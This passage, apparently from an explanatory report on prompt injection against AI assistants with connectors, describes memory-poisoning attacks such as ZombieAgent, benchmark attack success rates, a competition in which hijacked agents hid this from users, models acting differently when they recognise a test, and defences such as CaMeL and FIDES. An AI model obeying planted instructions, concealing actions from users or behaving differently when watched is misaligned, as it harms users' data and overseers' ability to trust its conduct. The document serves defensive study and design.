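A model might also choose tools less accurately simply because it has more of them. Three average connectors add roughly 31 to 46 tools. Li and colleagues offered their models at most five and mainly tested which of several suitable tools a model would prefer, so their results can't show whether accuracy falls when a model has dozens of tools.

Adding connectors may make an assistant somewhat worse at choosing tools. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 servers and found that 73% had repeated tool names, often generic ones like `read_file`. They also found 3,449 cases in which a description gave the wrong meaning for an input. A user who adds more connectors is more likely to have tools that look alike and at least one with a misleading description.

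Wordiness in a tool's description seems to matter less than whether its purpose is clear. In a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini chose concise descriptions only 1.5 percentage points more often than cluttered ones, compared with a gain of 11.6 points for descriptions that made a tool's purpose clear. If the same holds for long lists, five well-described connectors might cause less confusion than two vague ones, but these experiments didn't test that.

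### Text that stays in memory

Most text from a connector affects only the conversation in which the assistant reads it. If the assistant saves some of it to memory, the host can add that text to later conversations, where it looks like something the user once said.

*ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware in January 2026, shows how an attacker could use a file to plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. When the user shared a file containing Radware's instructions, ChatGPT saved two rules to its memory. The first was that whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT should read a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. Both rules stayed in force in new conversations, so the user had to share the file only once.

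The first rule presumably also let the attacker change the instructions later by sending another email with the same subject line, without modifying the memory again.

OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT from using memory after it had used a connector in the same conversation. But ChatGPT could still read the planted rule from memory first and then open the mailbox. Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. The separation between connectors and memory now appears looser, since ChatGPT can save information from some apps to memory.

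Radware's researchers mainly used the planted rules to steal data, but they also altered the medical history ChatGPT had stored about the user, which led it to give harmful advice. They don't report how often the altered history changed an answer.

Ordinary companies have also tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to do this. They came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries such as health and finance.

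Most of these links sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Unlike text in a planted document, this request arrives as the user's own message, which models learn to give more weight than a tool's reply. Free software lets any website add such a button.

Microsoft counted requests intended to plant recommendations in AI assistants, but it didn't estimate how many users had a recommendation planted or how many later answers changed. It found that the requests' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The count shows that legitimate businesses are trying to gain this kind of influence. Microsoft warns that documents and emails can carry the same requests.

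Users can check for planted memories in the settings of ChatGPT and Copilot, which both list what the assistant remembers and let users delete entries they don't recognise. An entry that reads like a normal preference is harder to spot. A manager, for example, might not remember whether they ever said they liked a particular vendor.

### Suggestions before the user asks

The prompts that ChatGPT suggests from connected apps can influence a conversation before it starts. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) describes ChatGPT Pulse, an early step toward such suggestions, which OpenAI presented as help for people who don't know what to ask.

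If the vendor of the paid upgrade emails the manager about a discount that ends on Friday, ChatGPT might suggest comparing upgrade options. The manager might then spend the morning on a purchase that wasn't on the agenda, and would later remember the question as their own. This is plausible, but no experiment described here has measured it.

Turning off these suggestions in ChatGPT's personalisation settings does not affect connected apps or scheduled tasks. Users can turn off memory separately, but OpenAI notes that generic suggestions may still appear afterwards.

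### Comparing answers with the connector on and off

A user can test for some of these effects by repeating a request with the connector on and off. In Claude, the "+" menu in a conversation has a switch for each connector.

Comparing one answer given with connected content to one given without it proves very little, because an assistant's answers vary between runs. The marketing research company SparkToro found that AI brand recommendations differ across nearly every query, according to Search Engine Journal. If an assistant recommends a product half the time regardless of connected content, two runs will disagree about that product half the time.

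The manager could test whether the small search service affects product advice as follows:

1. Choose a request that the assistant can answer either way and that changes nothing, such as "Which error-tracking product should a small team buy?" The status report wouldn't work, because without the tracker there is nothing to report.
2. Decide in advance what to count, for example whether the answer recommends a product made by the search company.
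3. Turn memory off, since a memory from an earlier conversation would affect both sets of answers.
4. Send the request ten times with the connector on and ten times with it off, alternating between the two. Use the same wording and model, and start a new conversation each time.

If the assistant recommends the product in nine of ten runs with the connector on and three of ten with it off, the connector probably affects the recommendation. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. A result of six against four is almost no evidence of an effect, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three.

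Connectors are supposed to improve answers with new information, so a clear difference doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. The manager would still have to read what the service returned and judge whether it justified the recommendation. If the answers differ even in runs where the assistant never called the service, the service's tool descriptions or server instructions are the more likely cause.

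Switching a connector off may also not remove all of its influence. Anthropic says that Claude won't use a connector the user has switched off, but doesn't say whether the connector's descriptions are removed from the context. Disconnecting the service entirely is a more reliable way to test the connector's effect.

Ten runs of each kind can reveal only large effects. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the manager would need nearly 400 runs with the connector on and as many with it off.

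## How often planted instructions succeed

AgentFlayer, ReLeak and similar attacks show that planted text can steer an assistant, but a demonstration needs only one successful run, so it doesn't show how often such text works. The project manager would need to know that to judge the risk in an ordinary status report. Researchers measure it as an attack success rate, the percentage of attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates for recent models range from 0% to more than 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in test design.

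### What a success rate counts

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains planted instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instructions and discloses sensitive information, and fails if the agent just writes the summary.

An agent that refused every request would never leak anything, so an attack success rate needs to be read alongside a measure of useful work. According to the company TinyFish, the most widely used test for planted instructions is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that measures how often attacks succeed, how well the agent works when nobody attacks it, and how well it works during an attack. VentureBeat reports that when Meta tested its own defences on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with the defences off.

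Filters can also raise false alarms. Taktile (2026) included harmless documents that look suspicious, such as one from a plastics business called Injection Molding Specialists Inc. A filter that reacted to the word "injection" would block that firm's paperwork.

Planted text can succeed without looking like a command. In a test by the AI security company Alice, an agent had to summarise documents for a business deal, and the cover memo falsely stated that the parties had waived legal privilege. Seven of eight models then put confidential legal analysis in the summary. Across all of Alice's office scenarios, the eight models failed 75% of the time on average.

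The same model can resist planted instructions very well in one setting and badly in another, as the table shows for Claude Opus 4.6. The coding and screen-control figures come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model). The browsing figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of later system-card results, and the last figure comes from Alice.

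| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| The same, by the 200th attempt, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
| Browsing the web, without safeguards | 80.4% |
| Browsing the web, with safeguards | 7.4% |
| Alice's office scenarios | 58% |

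### Repeated attempts and adaptive attackers

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which used what it considered very strong attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A company could therefore make its model look more resistant by publishing only the single-attempt figure.

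Success rates also depend on whether they count attempts or test environments. In a 2025 browser test, Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of all attempts that succeeded. An attacker who succeeded exactly once in every environment would score 1% by that measure, but 100% if the measure were the percentage of environments with at least one success.

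An adaptive attacker rewrites the planted text based on how the system responds. Google uses automated search to do this and considers weak attacks nearly useless for measuring a system's vulnerability. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. A test with only human attackers would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly safe, since they succeeded in 13% of scenarios while GPT-Red succeeded in 84% (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

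Researchers who tuned their attacks to 12 recently published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, because they had tested against weaker attacks or a fixed list of attacks.

Attackers need feedback to adapt their instructions. A stranger who emails the project manager can't see how the manager's assistant responds, but can open an account with the same assistant, connect a mailbox and test the text there until it works.

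### Tests with connectors and office tools

AgentDojo used simulated services. MCPTox, published in August 2025, was closer to real connectors because it drew on 45 real MCP servers. It tested poisoned tool descriptions, the method Invariant had demonstrated that spring. Both first tested models that their makers have since replaced, and researchers have moved on to harder tests. OpenAI reports that its latest models have "saturated" the commonly used tests, meaning the attacks in them now hardly ever work.

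Dingeto and Leeney (2026) say that most benchmarks cover only a handful of services and replay the same planted text. Their AgentRedBench has 215 scenarios across 24 business services of the kind people connect to assistants, such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. A language model generates the attacks. With no added guard, attacks succeeded 32% to 81% of the time against eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

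These rates are high partly because Dingeto and Leeney chose subtle cases, in which the user's request leaves unclear what the agent may do. If the manager asked an assistant to "sort out issue 398", and a comment asked for the customer's contract to be attached, a careful human assistant might hesitate too. Such cases are common with connectors because people rarely spell out what an assistant may not do. Both researchers work at StackOne Technologies, which builds integrations for AI agents.

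PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests the newest models. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones it had found in real products. The attackers' goals included stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission. The table gives selected results, based on five tries per case.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (95%) |
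|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are too close to rank. The list doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer OpenAI model. The gap between the first two and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model whose weights anyone can download, is far too large to be due to chance. This matters to users because a company can build an assistant on a cheap open model and connect it to the same mailbox without making the choice of model obvious.

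A newer version isn't always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro did clearly worse than Kimi K3, and planted instructions had the same 10.0% success rate against Claude Fable 5.2 as against the older Claude Opus 5. Grok did improve, with the rate falling from 91.4% for version 4.5 to 33.3% for version 4.7.

PromptArmor promotes the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. It looked for attacks that work, so its percentages reflect how often skilled attackers succeed. An average planted email would succeed less often.

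OpenAI's own figures are much lower. In its tests of instructions hidden in emails, files, web pages and tool replies, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks, which means 2.87% succeeded, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

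PromptArmor's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly nine times OpenAI's. Giving the attacker five tries can't explain the whole gap, because five independent tries, each with a 3.77% chance of success, would succeed at least once only about 17% of the time. The attacks and tasks must differ too. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust, and a model will probably do better against the kind of attack it has trained on than against other kinds.

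Anthropic has published results from Gray Swan's general test of planted instructions. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Against Opus 4.5, they succeeded in 33.6% of cases after only ten attempts. This suggests a large improvement within a year, though Gray Swan may not have used the same attacks both times.

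Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to planted instructions than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every test of planted instructions, but also warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The largest test was a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. To succeed, an attack had to hijack the agent and hide this from the user. They reported that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. This is weak evidence against any one model, because each faced about 21,000 attempts on average, so even one that failed once in 10,000 attempts would probably have failed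 during the competition. It is more informative that the successful attacks were hidden, because this shows that a user's failure to notice anything is poor evidence of safety.

### Browsers and code

Tests of browser agents differ from tests of connectors because a browser agent reads whole web pages and can click, download files and fill in forms, whereas a connector offers a fixed list of tools. Attack success rates in the browser tests have fallen fast. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80.4% of cases and against the later Claude Mythos Preview in one of 148. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios.

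The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. At a rate of 2.3%, a run like that would still happen about one time in twenty. A browser score is also a poor guide to a model's security in other work. PromptArmor's attacks on office tasks, for example, succeeded 10.0% of the time against Opus 5.

Tests of planted text can't cover attacks that bypass the model's judgement. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes how a different browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail. This could work even if Claude resisted every planted instruction, because the flaw was in how Claude for Chrome checked clicks.

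Coding figures need the same caution. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reported a 0% success rate for planted instructions in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% when the model operated a screen. Anthropic found that Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in agent work were in resisting planted instructions while coding, browsing and using a computer. None of these results comes from testing a chat assistant connected to a tracker and a cloud drive. AgentRedBench and FrontierBreach are closer to that setup.

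### Two hundred planted documents

A connected assistant reads new text every day, so a low rate for each planted document can add up. Suppose each one has a 0.5% chance of success and the assistant reads 200 of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

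At a success rate of 0.05% per document, the same 200 documents would give about a 10% chance of at least one success. At the 2.87% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol, at least one success would be almost certain, but only if all 200 were as effective as the attacks in OpenAI's test.

The calculation counts only planted documents, and most documents contain no planted instructions. If one email in 10,000 did, an assistant that read 20,000 emails a year would encounter two of them. At a success rate of 0.5% per planted email, the chance of a successful attack that year would be about 1%. But an attacker doesn't much care which users are affected, and one who gets the same email read by 100,000 assistants can expect around 500 successes at that rate.

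Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate the risk. If an attacker sends one text 200 times to the same assistant, the outcomes will tend to be the same, because whatever made the model ignore the first copy will probably make it ignore the rest. In the extreme case, 0.5% of texts always work and the others never do, so 200 copies of a randomly chosen text carry the same 0.5% risk as one copy.

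The Gray Swan figures for Opus 4.5 show this effect. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten tries and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The ten-try rate is close to the rate for independent attempts, but the 100-try rate is much lower, presumably because the attackers had used up the easy scenarios by then and were repeating themselves on hard ones.

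The risk can also be higher than 63%, because an attacker who learns from each failure doesn't face the same odds every time. If exactly one of 200 different texts works, the average success rate is 0.5%, as before, but an attacker who sends all of them is certain to succeed.

Earlier exposures can also make later ones more dangerous. The Next Web describes an experiment in which researchers connected a mailbox to an agent with long-term memory and sent the mailbox a single email. The email passed the usual spam filters, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions to memory without warning the user. The saved instructions could then affect every later conversation, as with Radware's planted rules in ChatGPT.

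### Attacks outside the laboratory

Planted text is already in circulation, as Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" links showed. Researchers have also found real résumés in which job seekers hid text in tiny white type, hoping that screening software would overrate them. These cases show that ordinary people seeking a recommendation or an interview will plant text when it's easy and might help them. They don't show how many criminals plant text to steal data.

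Confirmed thefts through connectors are much harder to find. The researchers who demonstrated the attacks on Copilot, Rovo and ChatGPT reported no real victims. Cross does cite an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, but we can't tell from an average cost how many breaches there were, whether they involved connectors, or how anyone established the cause.

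The lack of reports is only limited reassurance, because in several of the demonstrations victims would have had little chance of noticing the theft. Suppose only one victim in 100 discovered the theft and made it public. The chance of no public report would be about 5% with 300 victims and about 50% with 70. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against theft on a massive scale, which would probably have come to light, but it can't rule out dozens or even hundreds of cases.

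Attackers may also have had easier options. A thief who can get a password with an ordinary fake login page doesn't need to work out which assistant the victim uses and what is connected to it. That could change as more people connect their mailboxes to assistants, so a low number of past attacks is a weak guide to the next few years.

Laboratory rates don't measure how often planted instructions succeed in real use, because most tests start with the planted text already in the model's input. In real use, the assistant first has to retrieve the text, and the later steps of the attack also have to work. If an email had a 10% chance of being retrieved and a 5% chance of success once the model read it, the overall rate would be 0.5%. Many tests also leave out the safeguards that providers add to their products, which made a tenfold difference for Opus 4.6 in the browser.

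Other differences cause laboratory tests to understate the risk. Real attackers are not limited to five or 100 attempts. Developers also train their models against published attack methods, but real attackers can keep a method secret until they use it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic's audit of the general behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did. The audit did not measure resistance to planted instructions, and cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If a model is more careful when an email looks like part of an experiment, planted instructions will succeed less often in the laboratory than in a real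 mailbox.

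## Technical limits that do not depend on the user noticing

The project manager can't inspect every comment and article the assistant reads, and with enough planted documents, even a low success rate for each makes a successful attack likely. Some defences don't depend on the manager noticing anything. Those that rely on a model's judgement make an attack less likely to succeed. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce rules that prevent a particular outcome, such as an email to an address outside the company, even when planted text has completely misled the model.

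### Training and filters

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, with the provider's first, the user's second and text from tools last. During training, the model reads documents that contain instructions and earns a reward for treating those instructions as information. A separate filter, often a smaller model, checks incoming text and removes or flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), classes both methods as heuristic because neither can guarantee that an attack will fail.

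Training can also make a model ignore text it should report. If the customer writes "please escalate this to your director", the manager would want the status report to mention the request. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measured this effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that followed instructions in its data 49.1% of the time. A training method called SecAlign cut that to 0.7%, but the model then ignored the text 26.1% of the time, up from 7.7%. It still handled the text correctly 67.0% of the time, up from 50.2%. With another method, ASIDE, the model followed the instructions 5.7% of the time, but it handled the text correctly only 39.6% of the time.

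*AttriGuard* (2026) found that running an assistant with a simple filter takes about as long as running it with no defence, or even less time, because the filter leaves the main model less text to process.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has an auto mode in which a model blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Willison reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested three Claude models in this mode in July 2026, and that none of its 720 attempted attacks, based on 72 scenarios, succeeded. Attempts at the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a harmful software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

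Checking actions as well as text seems to help. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested defences in pairs and found that 7.1% of attacks succeeded on average when both defences only filtered or modified text, compared with 1.7% when one of them restricted or checked tool calls. But adding more defences can make an assistant much less useful. With one set of four, no attacks succeeded but the assistant completed only 5.0% of ordinary tasks, while with one of the pairs, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and it completed 77.5%.

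### Limits on combinations

OpenAI tells companies that controls on agents "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". A simple way to achieve this is to deny an agent some combinations of abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

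- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

The third property is broader than Willison's, since it covers deleting a file as well as sending one. If an agent needs all three, someone has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check.

In Meta's example, an email assistant can satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by working without access to real private data. It can also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

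The manager has fewer options because the tracker alone provides the first two properties, since it holds both internal issues and customers' comments. The manager therefore has to remove the third property by making the tracker and drive read-only and turning off web search and the small search service. The assistant could still write the status report but couldn't look up error E-1107.

The manager could solve that problem by starting a separate conversation with both search tools on and the tracker, drive and memory off, and typing in only the error code. If the manager then pastes an article into the first conversation, any planted text comes with it, but that conversation cannot send data out.

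Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session, in which an agent browses the web first and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The reverse order would be unsafe because the agent would already have private data in its context when it went online.

The Rule of Two limits what an agent can do, and Meta acknowledges that some useful tasks don't fit it, such as background jobs where stopping for approval is disruptive. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations who accept the same trade-off and deliberately design agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

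### Why read-only connectors can leak

A read-only connector can't delete a file or close an issue, but its requests can still carry data out. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) planted text that told agents to open an attacker's web address with a read-only tool. Without a defence, the attack worked in 85 of 168 attempts on eight open models, most of them small.

The risk of such a request depends on who receives it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page about an optional security setting, ranks connectors' actions by risk. It rates reading from a trusted app as a fairly unlikely way for data to escape, although the app can hold data worth stealing. For untrusted apps, OpenAI recommends against even read actions. Over a read-only connection, the manager's cloud drive and the small search service both receive search terms, but the drive's provider already stores the files, while the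 search company has no other access to the team's data.

### Limits on where data can go

Lockdown Mode closes many of ChatGPT's sinks. ChatGPT may no longer display images in its answers, and deep research and agent mode are off. It can't download files for analysis, and it reads only saved copies of web pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing therefore sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

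OpenAI intends the setting for people with sensitive data, since it removes useful features. On a personal account, it blocks live access to outside services when that access conflicts with its protections, so the manager might not get a status report from the tracker. In a company workspace, administrators decide which apps and actions stay available. Even with the setting on, text planted in a saved web page or an uploaded file can still change an answer. Willison likes the design because it doesn't rely on a model that an attacker could mislead. He also infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

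Hosts can instead allow requests only to approved domains, but Superhuman and other products have let data out through their approved lists. In 2025, researchers registered an expired domain that was still on the approved list for Salesforce's AI agent and used it to leak data from the agent. In January 2026, PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, through Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can also have an account. Whoever maintains an approved list has to consider who controls each address and who else can use it.

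OpenAI's Parameter Constraints apply the same idea to the individual fields of a tool. OpenAI suggests limiting an email tool to company addresses and Drive file sharing to people within the company. Administrators can also restrict incoming content, for example by allowing the model to fetch GitHub issues only from the organisation's own repositories, or to search only for emails from approved senders. The model receives the constraints in advance, so it can explain to the user why it can't do something. The constraints still apply if planted text causes the model to attempt a prohibited action.

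OpenAI's June whitepaper describes "Manage Domains" as a way to restrict outgoing calls to approved domains. The current help page for administrators instead describes it as a limit, by email domain, on which accounts members can connect. A limit on accounts would keep a personal mailbox out of the workspace, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from using a company mailbox to email an attacker.

Administrators can also keep some private data away from the assistant. According to OpenAI, they can exclude SharePoint documents and Outlook emails that have a chosen sensitivity label, such as "confidential". The Outlook exclusion doesn't check labels inside attachments. For Google Drive, administrators can block whole shared drives but not single files.

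### Labels that follow the data

This kind of sensitivity label controls whether the assistant can open a document. Information-flow control extends this by keeping a label on every piece of data as the assistant copies, summarises and combines it. Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call.

The best-known design for assistants grew out of a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside content. That content goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model stores its answers under names such as `$email-summary-1`, so the privileged model can have the host display a summary without reading it.

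In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes, so text planted in them can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, although it never saw the planted text.

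The researchers' own system, CaMeL, works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program, calling tools and the quarantined model where the program requires it.
3. The interpreter gives each value a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. A value derived from other values inherits their labels. If an email is untrusted, so is an address that the quarantined model extracted from it.
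5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, this is ordinary code that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

In Bob's case, a policy could allow email only to trusted addresses and ask the user about any other.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses similar labels but lets the planning model work step by step. The model can read a result directly unless doing so would make its context less trusted or more secret. In that case, FIDES gives the model only a name that stands for the result.

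When FIDES combines two values, it keeps only the readers allowed to see both. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. For possible writers, FIDES keeps everyone on either list. If the same lists showed who can edit each document, all four people could have influenced the summary.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The assistant may take an action with consequences, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced that action. It may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

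Some tasks depend on what an untrusted document contains. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever an email requests a meeting, the planning model's next step depends on whether the email contains such a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. A false answer could still cause an unwanted calendar entry, but an attacker can't use a yes or no to pass a new instruction to the planning model.

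### The status report with labels

For the manager's request, CaMeL's privileged model might write a program like this:

```
issues = search_issues(project="Website", status="open")
plans  = search_drive("Website project plans")
query  = ask_quarantined("What should we search for?", issues, plans)
fixes  = search_service(query)
report = ask_quarantined("Write a status report.", issues, plans, fixes)
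```

Suppose a comment under issue 398 contains an instruction to copy the recovery plan into the search query, and only the manager and two colleagues can open that plan. The first three lines produce these labels:

| Value | Who could have written it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `issues` | The team and the customer | The team |
| `plans` | The manager and two colleagues | The manager and two colleagues |
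| `query` | The team and the customer | The manager and two colleagues |

The interpreter stops the call on the fourth line because the search company would receive the query and isn't one of the permitted readers. The policy doesn't examine the wording, so disguising the stolen text wouldn't help the attacker. The interpreter would also stop the call if nobody had planted anything and the model had added details from the plan only to improve the results.

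The policy would stop the query even if it contained only "E-1107", because the quarantined model wrote it after reading the plan. An administrator could make an exception for error codes. The program would use the quarantined model to extract a code from the issues alone, consisting of "E-" and four digits, and the policy would allow values in that format to go to the search service. There are only 10,000 such codes, so a code couldn't hold a sentence from the recovery plan. FIDES supports such exceptions by recording in the label how much information a value can hold.

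Suppose the comment contains an instruction to mark issue 412 as resolved. In CaMeL, the program has no line that edits an issue, and the quarantined model can't add one. In FIDES, the planning model could read the comment, but that model's context would then be untrusted, and the first policy would block the edit.

The labels also apply to the finished report. The host can show it to the manager, who is a permitted reader. If the manager had asked the assistant to email it to a director who can't open the recovery plan, the interpreter would stop the email or ask for approval, depending on the policy.

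The example also shows a weakness of planning in advance. In the ordinary run, the model looked for the recovery plan because issue 412 mentioned it. CaMeL's privileged model never reads the issue, so it has to plan a drive search without evidence that the drive contains anything useful.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The policies reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero. But they also reduced the share of tasks the ordinary agent completed from 84% to 42%, averaged over AgentDojo's four simulated settings. FIDES completed 50% under the same policies. With o1, an early reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some of the failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks involve following instructions in a file, which the policies are supposed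 to prevent.

Xu and colleagues compared several defences, including Progent and their own system, CapLite, on 15 open models, 13 of them small enough to run on a good personal computer. In Progent, the agent's own model writes the rules about which tool calls to allow.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
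| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but more than half of the tasks that worked without it failed with it. Small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, in one model's case 68% of the time. Because providers usually charge by the token, CaMeL would cost roughly three times as much as an undefended agent.

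Better models lose less of their ability to complete tasks when CaMeL is added. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 completed 77.0% of tasks with CaMeL and 98.4% without it. In the same test, CaMeL stopped only 54.8% of attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that type commands into a computer and found no clear security gain, though it limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. A guarantee about tool calls may offer little protection if one of the tools can run any command.

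CaMeL is also slow. In a test with the model Qwen3-max, *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL and 6.3 without a defence. *ActGuard* (2026) measured 212 seconds per task on a different benchmark, AgentDyn, where CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks under attack. Both papers propose competing defences, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, but both measured waits that few people would accept.

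### Designs from 2026

Newer designs are meant to keep the guarantee while taking less time. ToolFence took 10.3 seconds in the same test. It approves calls without consulting a model if they match a plan made beforehand, and has a separate model review the rest.

CapLite uses simpler rules. It selects which changes to make before it reads any outside text, and allows a change without confirmation only if the recipient, amount or other critical detail appears word for word in the user's request. If the manager asks the assistant to send the report to `dana@example.com`, a planted comment can't change the address. But for a request to write to "whoever reported issue 398", CapLite has to ask for confirmation because the address appears only in the tracker.

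CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the program before running it. Before any call to the tracker, it could reject a program that sends text from the drive to the search service and give the privileged model feedback on what to fix. This saves the time and tokens that CaMeL would use on a plan that later fails. CaMeLoT still can't check rules that depend on the exact list of readers until the program runs.

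In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested their system, FlowSeal, with a real agent connected to Gmail and Notion through MCP. They studied attacks in which outsiders extract private data through ordinary-looking requests, without planting instructions. In one such attack on the live agent, a defence that relied on the model's own judgement leaked 34.7% of the protected items, while FlowSeal leaked none. Across the researchers' tests, FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. FlowSeal intercepts every call that writes or shares something, so the agent can't skip the check, but the check still relies on a separate model to judge whether the outgoing text reveals a protected record.

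### What labels miss

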